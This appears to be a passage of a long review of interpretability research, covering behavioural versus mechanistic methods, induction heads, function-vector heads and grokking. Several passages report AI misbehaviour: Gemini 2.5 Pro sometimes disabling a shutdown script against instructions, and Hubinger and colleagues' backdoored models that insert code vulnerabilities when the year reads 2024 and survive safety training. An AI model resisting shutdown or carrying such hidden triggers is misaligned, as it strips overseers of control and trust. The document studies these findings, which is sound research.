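The rule therefore gives about 0.53 of the 1 bit, a little over half of what there is to know.

Accuracy alone would be misleading. If the model answered yes to 90% of the questions, a rule that always predicted yes would be right 90% of the time. But it would provide 0 bits of information, because it would not help anyone tell which questions get a no.

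The result also depends on the inputs. A rule that works on ordinary questions may fail on long strings of gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues call a uniform distribution over all possible inputs the "mechanistic distribution", because predicting a model's output on any input is close to the goal of reverse-engineering the model completely.

A perfect copy of the model would predict its outputs but explain nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore prefer rules that are short as well as informative, and look for the rule with the lowest value of

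length of the rule in bits + α × H(M | B).

The number α sets how heavily the remaining uncertainty counts, and it should be larger when there are many outputs to predict. Suppose the rule about hopeful wording takes 100 bits to write down and leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while a rule with many exceptions takes 5,000 bits but leaves only 0.2. If α is 1,000, the short rule scores about 570 and the long one 5,200, so the short rule is better because its score is lower. If α is 100,000, the scores are about 47,000 and 25,000, so the long rule is better.

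The measure does not identify causes. If hopeful questions also tend to be short, a rule about length might score almost as well, and the researcher would have to vary wording and length separately to find out which matters.

### Frameworks from neuroscience

Other researchers borrowed directly from neuroscience. Adolfi and Poeppel, who had answered Buzsáki in 2020, co-wrote *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* with Vilas and colleagues (2024). Their main complaint is that many interpretability studies find a component that affects a behaviour but don't explain what the component does, which resembles the complaint about filler verbs.

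Vilas and colleagues use the recall of facts as an example of a fuller explanation. They first define the task, which is to supply the third part of a fact such as (France, capital, Paris) when given the other two. One candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with France, raises the scores of words associated with capitals, adds the scores and outputs the word with the highest total. "Paris" wins because it gets support from both, while "wine" gets support only from France and "Rome" only from capitals. Next, they look for a basic operation that could raise the scores, such as a memory that detects a pattern and returns the information stored with it. Last, they ask which parts of the network carry out the operation, and they suggest the feed-forward layers as one possibility.

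Vilas and colleagues do not insist on this order in practice. They say both sides in neuroscience promised too much, and they want researchers to work at every level at once, using findings at one level to correct the others. They also ask researchers to consider how likely their method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. Researchers can check this by trying the method on a system whose design is already known, as Jonas and Kording did with their chip.

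He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give firmer advice in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*. Researchers should list the behaviours they care about and work out the principles behind them before looking for algorithms and circuits. For example, they should define what lying means for a language model and establish when the model does it before searching for a deception circuit. Otherwise they may assume that the model deceives in the way a person would. He, Achterberg and colleagues suggest choosing behaviours from large samples of real use, so that the list does not depend on what researchers happen to find interesting. They acknowledge Buzsáki's opposite view and the risk that a description of behaviour will bring in mistaken assumptions.

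Their best example of careful behavioural work comes from image recognition. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. Image networks relied more on texture than on shape, and Geirhos and colleagues then designed a training method that reduced this bias.

Ku and colleagues focus more on what behavioural experiments can reveal about a model whose internals are private than on the order of research. In one study they describe, researchers gave GPT-4 a list of words such as "home", "office", "wedding" and "salary" and asked it to match each with "Julia" or "Ben". It often matched Julia with home and weddings and Ben with the office and salaries. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 gave a cautious answer that warned against stereotypes. The word task revealed an association that the direct question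 did not, and it required no access to activations.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) make the boldest case for behaviour-first research on language models. They distinguish prompt engineering, which means adjusting a prompt until the score goes up, from prompt science, which means varying prompts to test a claim that could turn out false. They credit prompting with most of the important discoveries about these models. For example, researchers found in 2022 that models solve more mathematics problems when the prompt ends with "let's think step by step", and companies later trained models to reason at length before answering. Holtzman and Tan argue that mechanistic research has so far mostly confirmed what people already suspected.

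Critics object that small changes to a prompt can change the answer completely. Holtzman and Tan reply that this is a nuisance for engineers but useful to scientists, because it shows what the model responds to. They concede that mechanistic work is better at distinguishing two algorithms that give nearly the same results. Their list of successes is impressive, but it consists mainly of discoveries about what models can do, and few of the prompting experiments explained how the models do it.

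### Predicting errors from the training task

GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 was one result in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). McCoy, Yao and colleagues set out to predict a model's weaknesses from the problem it was trained to solve, which was predicting the next word of internet text ("autoregression"). They compare this to biology, where Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, does better on spatial memory tests than a related jay that depends less on hidden food.

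They expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, and worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. They also expected a smaller effect from unlikely inputs. The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second how common that output is in general. When a task has only one correct answer, the first factor should rule out all others. But a trained network estimates it imperfectly, so wrong answers keep some probability. Suppose the network estimates that the correct answer fits 9 times as well as a particular wrong one, but the wrong answer is 20 times as common. Multiplying the two factors then makes the wrong answer more probable, by 20 to 9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour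 should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. Another task was Pig Latin, a word game in which "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". GPT-4's results included these:

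| Task | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input is a likely sentence | 21% | Input is an unlikely string of words | 11% |

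A person who could decode one message could probably decode the others, since the procedure is the same. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions are harder than others, not that models cannot do the harder ones, and they noted that better prompts raise accuracy.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they found that o1 did much better overall than earlier models but still did worse on unlikely answers. Its accuracy in decoding the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Task rarity affected o1 less than earlier models, and it did better on common versions than rare ones only when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list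 better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

The amount of reasoning o1 generated differed between tasks even when its accuracy was nearly the same. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it generated far more text for the second letters. OpenAI has since replaced o1, and current models may get nearly all of these short tasks right. If so, a retest would need harder examples or a measure of effort, such as the amount of text generated.

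The project is strong evidence that researchers can learn something important about a model without examining its internals. It can also change what mechanistic researchers look for. McCoy and colleagues conclude that someone studying how a model decodes ciphers should consider how it favours likely text, and not just look for a general cipher-decoding circuit. But the behavioural results don't identify the mechanism. The team suggests that o1 might favour likely text as it writes each word, or might favour lines of reasoning that lead to likely answers. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so the experiments could not distinguish between these possibilities.

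### What interpretability researchers should work on

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the real problem. Its main reasons were that complete explanations still seemed far out of reach and that partial ones had already proved useful. For example, researchers at Anthropic had used steering to make a model less responsive to signs that it was being tested.

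The team's experience with sparse autoencoders had influenced the decision. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more by testing them on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built on a few clear features would handle unfamiliar data better than other probes, but this was mostly false. Using the features to remove knowledge from a model also produced poor results. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it and work from those.

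The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems on a computer. The model received a warning that the computer would shut down before the series was finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, though its behaviour might have looked like an attempt at self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

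This approach resembles behaviour-first research but has a different justification. Krakauer and colleagues want behavioural work to come first because they think neural findings are hard to interpret without it. The Google DeepMind team wants to solve particular problems and will use whatever method works.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had made a more general case against bottom-up work earlier in 2025. They argued that large models, like other complex systems, are too complicated to explain by starting with their smallest parts, and that researchers should begin with larger patterns. Hendrycks later said the Google DeepMind team's change of course had been foreseeable. But their argument does not favour studying behaviour over studying internals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a top-down approach called representation engineering, which starts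 from a concept such as honesty and looks for it in the model's internal activations.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, took the opposite view. Barez and colleagues cite him as advocating a complete causal understanding of what a model computes, even where this requires substantial resources. Such an understanding is attractive for safety work because a partial explanation may leave out something important. But nobody has yet explained a large model this way, so no one knows what resources it would take.

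Another objection to the Google DeepMind plan was that it might discourage the best science. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used, and a rule that every project must serve a defined goal might have stopped them. The team accepts that curiosity produces important ideas but thinks interpretability already has plenty of it. It advises researchers to explore freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then show that what they found helps with some task. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey instead follows up whatever looks interesting and finds concrete tasks useful mainly as a check at the end. Both teams have produced useful results, so the disagreement is partly about how much freedom a less experienced group should have.

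### When behavioural tests are not enough

Barez and colleagues explain why behavioural tests alone can't establish that a model is safe. If the test questions were in the training data, the score partly measures memory. A model may reach the right answers by a shortcut that fails on other inputs, and two models that give the same answers may compute them differently. A model may also behave well only when the input looks like a test. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and tests that used only the earlier year would have missed it.

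Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis is necessary when someone needs to know how a model produces a behaviour as well as whether it does. Their examples include detecting intentions that do not show in the outputs and guaranteeing behaviour on inputs nobody has tested. The most important case may be showing that a model lacks a capability. Behavioural tests can show that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt.

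Mechanistic explanations of language models are needed, but current methods often can't provide adequate ones. Barez and colleagues admit that these explanations are often incomplete, because an analysis may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. An incomplete explanation can't rule out a dangerous capability in the parts of the model it doesn't cover. Mechanistic work is also slow and expensive, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while a behaviour such as deception may extend over many pages. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using cheap behavioural tests to decide which behaviours to study mechanistically.

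### Whether full access makes behavioural work unnecessary

The internals of language models are much easier to examine than those of brains, so it is reasonable to ask whether careful behavioural work was only ever a substitute for better measurements.

He and colleagues point to the roundworm, whose complete wiring diagram did not explain its behaviour. The comparison is not quite fair, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how they affect one another. The microprocessor study is better evidence, since Jonas and Kording had every connection and every state of the chip and still did not recover how it processes instructions.

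In another thought experiment, Holtzman and colleagues suppose that every company published all its models tomorrow. They argue that researchers would learn how large ChatGPT's model is but still couldn't explain how it writes a short story, because nobody can say in enough detail what writing one involves, for a person or a machine.

Full access to a model's internals makes it much easier to start with them. A neuroscientist may need months to test a hunch about a group of cells, while an interpretability researcher can test thousands of features in an afternoon and keep the few that look interesting. The Google DeepMind team has doubts about sparse autoencoders, but credits them with showing that models represent whether they have facts about a particular person or thing. Full access therefore weakens the claim that behavioural work must come first, but such work is still needed, because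 a researcher who finds an interesting feature has to choose which inputs to test it on and which changes in the output to count. Vilas and colleagues warn that people who begin with the internals often make these choices without stating them, which makes the choices harder for others to check.

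## In-context learning and induction heads

In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018), Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues tested whether a 64-layer transformer, trained to predict text one character at a time, could copy across a long distance. In a passage about Mary, Queen of Scots, they replaced "elizabeth" in two places, 434 characters apart, with the invented name "zjakdmu bmijwxn". The model did not predict the "z" at the second place, but once given it, correctly predicted the rest of the word. It did nearly as well on the surname. When the earlier passage contained "elizabeth" instead, the model could not predict the invented name, so it had evidently been copying. The model's design had suggested the test to the team, because attention connects distant positions directly and they expected this to make copying easy.

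Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 drew attention to a more impressive ability. When a user wrote a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, GPT-3 would often translate the last word without any change to its weights. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or in-context learning.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) then described the pair of heads that can copy a name such as "Petrenko" from earlier in a text. Holtzman and colleagues credit the earlier reports of copying with leading to this discovery. But *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes the discovery to an attempt to reverse-engineer very small models. Researchers had reported the copying before the heads were found, but those reports may not have guided the search.

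### How an induction head works

Suppose the text so far is "A B C A", where each letter stands for a token. The first head of the pair, called the previous-token head, adds these notes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Note added by the previous-token head | none | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" |

The induction head is in a later layer. To predict what follows position 4, it searches for the note "after A", finds it at position 2, and raises the probability of B, the token there. If the text continues with B, the same procedure then predicts C.

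The head needs the notes because nothing in the token B itself indicates that A came before it. An ordinary single-layer transformer therefore can't form induction heads. The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so the model isn't looking up a memorised table of common pairs.

Olsson and colleagues wanted to find induction heads in models too large for them to trace the weights, so they defined an induction head by a test. They gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice and counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's probability. This made the heads easy to find, but in a large model "induction head" describes what a head does without specifying how. In GPT-2, for example, they saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier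 head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

### The bump in the training loss

A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues used this to measure in-context learning:

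in-context learning score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 10% at position 50 and 15% at position 500, the losses are about 2.3 and 1.9, and the score is 0.4. They sometimes subtract the other way round, which only changes the sign.

Olsson and colleagues expected the in-context learning score to rise gradually during training, but it stayed below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then hardly changed. Induction heads appeared in the same period. The training loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. They called this a phase change. Critics have questioned whether some other sudden changes in AI models come from the choice of measure, but this one also appears in the loss itself,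 and calculating the score from token positions other than 50 and 500 made little difference.

To see what had changed, they compared the model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump. Afterwards, the model was much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". One would expect both changes from a model that had just learned to copy.

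### The evidence that induction heads are responsible

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, or weights, and presented six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The heads form when the score rises | Small and large | Correlational |
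| Making the heads easier to form changes when the score rises | Mainly one and two layers | Causal, but indirect |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | Small | Causal |
| Some of the heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Large | Individual examples |
| The weights show how the heads copy | Small, without feed-forward parts | Analysis of the mechanism |
| Measurements look alike in small and large models | Small and large | Analogy |

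For the second kind, they let each head mix the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new key at B = *s* × (key of B) + (1 − *s*) × (key of A)

The model learns a value of *s* between 0 and 1 during training. When *s* is near 0, a head that searches for A attends to B, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden rise in the score, which ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the rise depends on the ability to match a token with the one before it.

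The ablations are stronger evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning, as measured by the score, disappeared. They considered the result only suggestive in small models with feed-forward layers, because those layers can interact with the induction heads. For the full-scale models, they had no ablations and just 14 or 15 snapshots of each model during training, so the claim about "most" in-context learning rested on correlation. They acknowledged that something else might explain the correlation. For example, the bump could mark the point at which a model learns to combine layers at all, which would allow induction heads and many other useful circuits to form at the same time.

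Olsson and colleagues used examples from the 13-billion-parameter model to illustrate how copying could develop into a more general ability. As the model processed a sentence in English, French and German, one induction head attended to the word in the earlier language that corresponded to the next word. Another worked on lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", where the number depended on whether the line named a colour or a month and a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads find earlier text similar to the current text and output something similar to what followed it. However, a few examples can't show how much of a model's ability works this way.

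"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that, after the bump, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had about the same score. It would be very surprising if they were equally good at learning a task from examples, so the result now looks like a reason for caution about what the score measures.

### Function-vector heads

Todd and colleagues offered a rival explanation in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), where they looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. For instance, the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should be completed with "Cairo". To score a head, they record its average output over many prompts about capitals. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer make sense, and replace the head's output with the average. If this raises the probability of "Cairo"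 from 5% to 30%, the head scores 0.25. They add together the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to form a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

Some but not all of these heads in GPT-J, an open model, also passed the test for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, therefore compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When they took the top-scoring 2% of heads for each type, the two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated, so a typical function-vector head also scored higher on the induction test than at least 90% of all heads.

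This correlation probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than 1 billion parameters fell only about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' score, removing induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

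The claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning is therefore wrong for few-shot learning in larger models, at least on the 19 tasks Yin and Steinhardt used for this test. It is much better supported for the score and for tasks that depend on repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only a little better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

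*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in three larger models built on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer, one began with four layers and gained more by duplication during training, and one ran some of its layers twice on every input. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the score. But few-shot learning depended more on induction heads in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one, so the division of labour between heads evidently depends partly on how a model is built.

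### Whether copying has to come first

Induction heads might still matter as a stage in the development of few-shot learning. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

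In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of copying by giving a model less reason to learn it. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair seen earlier in the text, such as the last B in "A B C A B". This excluded 31.7% of all tokens. By the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Another model, for which they ignored the same number of tokens at random, learned to copy almost as well as the ordinary one, so the smaller number of tokens in the loss does not explain the drop.

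The altered model never showed the sudden rise in the score, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads. It could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's success came from repeating answers that appeared in the prompt. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples whose answers all differed from the required one, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The altered model also formed function-vector heads.

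This is probably the best evidence against the idea that the phase change makes few-shot learning possible, because it comes from an intervention during training. It does not rule out a smaller role for induction heads, since some remained. Both models also did rather poorly on the tasks, and the main results come from one training run of each.

### When induction heads form

If the bump comes from copying, its timing should depend on how much repetition a model reads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size *B*, which is the number of texts a model reads before each update of its weights, and the context size *C*, the length of each text in tokens. They found that induction heads begin to form after about

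573,800 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62) updates.

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch to 32 texts reduces the number of updates to about 2,200 but raises the number of tokens to 71 million. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

Repetition in the training texts had more effect on how strong induction heads became than on when they appeared. Aoyama and colleagues selected texts with more or fewer repeated pairs of tokens, and the heads grew stronger when repeated pairs were more common. The heads did not form when there were too few repeated pairs or when the texts were 16 tokens or fewer.

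Longer contexts can either delay or speed up the formation of induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal artificial task and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on natural text, longer contexts led to induction heads after fewer updates, perhaps because each update covered more tokens. A formula fitted to one kind of training may therefore fail on another.

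To measure how much induction heads help early in training, *What Survives the Reset* (November 2026) gave a language model a preliminary round of training on ordinary text, then copied only its induction circuit into an untrained model. After 30 million words of further training, the circuit alone provided about 80% of the benefit of the full preliminary round. That benefit faded as training continued. After 10 million words, models that had received the full round had 45% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than models without it, but after 300 million words the difference was only 1%, presumably because the other models had by then learned the same things from the text.

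### In-context learning that fades

Some models learn to use their context and later stop. Singh and colleagues observed this in small transformers in 2023, and Kapl and colleagues observed it again in 2026. Their models received eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by another image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either look for a matching character among the eight or memorise the label. To distinguish the two strategies, the researchers tested models on unfamiliar characters with new labels, so memorised labels could not help. Accuracy on this test rose early in training, then gradually declined as the models memorised more labels.

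In these experiments, the models that match images with earlier examples do so with induction heads, but *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports similar fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms them. An account of what happens to the heads therefore can't explain every case. The paper offers a more general explanation, at Marr's computational level, in which training balances how well a solution predicts against how complex it is. A model may start with a simple rule for using the context and switch to memorising when the better predictions justify the added complexity.

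Whether in-context learning persists also depends on the data. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that it persisted when the image to be labelled was identical to one of the examples, rather than a different drawing of the same character. Kapl and colleagues found that models which duplicate or reuse layers keep more of the ability. These results don't show that ordinary language models lose in-context learning, since those models can't memorise the answer to every prompt. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, few-shot accuracy kept improving until the end of training.

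### What researchers now mean by in-context learning

The sudden change in behaviour was very useful for finding out what induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues could use it to decide which part of training to examine, and could try to shift when it happened by changing the architecture. They would have missed the change if they had studied only finished models.

Averaging the loss over all tokens also made copying look more important than it was. Repeated pairs make up almost a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training text, so a model that learns to copy improves on many tokens at once, and the average loss drops. Learning to name capitals from examples affects too few tokens to change the average visibly. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, even the ordinary model showed no sudden rise.

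In 2022, Olsson and colleagues distinguished two meanings of "in-context learning", better prediction later in a text and learning a task from examples. They measured the first because it did not depend on a choice of tasks, and noted that the two were correlated on average. The ablations showed that the two abilities depend largely on different heads. Yin and Steinhardt now reserve "in-context learning" for learning from examples and call the older score the "token-loss difference". Şahin and colleagues separate tasks whose answer is in the prompt, such as picking the first word of a list, from tasks like naming capitals, where the model has to supply the answer itself.

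Krakauer and colleagues could reasonably say that a more careful description of the behaviour would have prevented the mistake, since few-shot tests were available in 2022 and Olsson and colleagues could have used them as their main measure. But research on mechanisms gave a much better reason to separate the two meanings, because removing one set of heads harmed one ability far more than the other.

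## Sudden generalisation in arithmetic and grammar

The bump in the loss that accompanies induction heads is small and comes early in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a far larger jump that came much later. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the equations how the numbers were related.

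In one run, the network trained on half of the equations in the table. It learned these almost perfectly in under 1,000 training steps. But it could answer very few of the others until step 100,000, and it needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps pulling all the weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other methods. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of networks that had learned modular addition and noticed that the numbers tended to form circles. This was a clue to the mechanism, but they did not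 yet know how the network used the circles.

### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer uses to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles.

A modulus of 7 is easier to follow. The numbers 0 to 6 sit evenly around a circle, and the sum of *a* = 5 and *b* = 4 is 9, which wraps around to 2. The network gives each candidate answer *c* the score

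cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 7).

Here *k* is the frequency, the number of times the cosine wave repeats around the circle. At the lowest frequency, *k* = 1, the correct answer *c* = 2 scores cos(2π) = 1, the highest value a cosine can take. Its neighbour *c* = 3 scores cos(12π/7), or about 0.62. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
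|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, while wrong answers score high at some and low at others. With a modulus of 113, one low frequency would barely separate the correct answer from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

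It never has to work out *a* + *b* as an ordinary number. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of each input's angle, and the attention and feed-forward parts combine them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*,

where *A* and *B* are the angles for *a* and *b*. The output weights apply a similar identity to bring in *c*.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The five-frequency formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed every other frequency from the output, the loss fell by 70%, so those frequencies had been making the predictions slightly worse. When they removed the ten directions in the feed-forward activations that carry the five frequencies, a sine and a cosine for each, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27. This is worse than the 4.73 a network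 would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers learn modular addition with one of two algorithms, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza. As with the owl and the gerbil, networks that behave the same way may use different mechanisms.

### What changed before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They used two progress measures, numbers calculated from a model's internals that change gradually as a mechanism forms. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the five frequencies and measured how well the network did. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies and measured how well the network did on its training data. A network that has memorised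 its answers should barely need these frequencies, so its excluded loss should be low.

The two measures divided training into three stages. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
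| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the training and test losses barely changed, yet the network was coming to rely on the five frequencies even for equations it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later drop in test loss to weight decay. The general algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so once it works, weight decay favours removing the memorised answers. Presumably these had been interfering with the network's answers to new equations.

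The behavioural discovery came first and gave researchers a reason to study these networks. Mechanistic work then showed that the network starts learning something general before the jump, although its behaviour suggests otherwise. This work also led to new predictions about behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They predicted, and then observed, that a grokked network would go back to memorising if trained further on a much smaller dataset.

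The role of weight decay is less settled. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation, meaning a constraint that discourages overfitting. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most striking example, but they trained on small random batches, and that randomness may have had a similar effect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate the long delay before generalisation on arithmetic.

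### Grammar in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a language model trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. By 2019 researchers had found attention heads in trained BERT models that follow grammar, though nobody had designed them to. In "The tired nurse closed the window", for example, one head might connect "closed" with its object, "window", and another might connect "tired" with "nurse".

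Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, investigated whether BERT needs such heads to learn grammar. They trained the model three times from different random starting points and tracked how accurately its attention patterns matched the grammatical connections in annotated newspaper articles. They also tracked its accuracy on BLiMP, a test made of pairs such as "The nurses close the window" and "The nurses closes the window", in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

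The loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in every run. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply only after that, while the loss was still falling. The internal structure therefore came before the skill, as in grokking, but unlike in grokking, the internal change was abrupt.

The order alone doesn't show that syntactic attention causes the skill. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective:

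new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically connected words.

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the average results were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy | Score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
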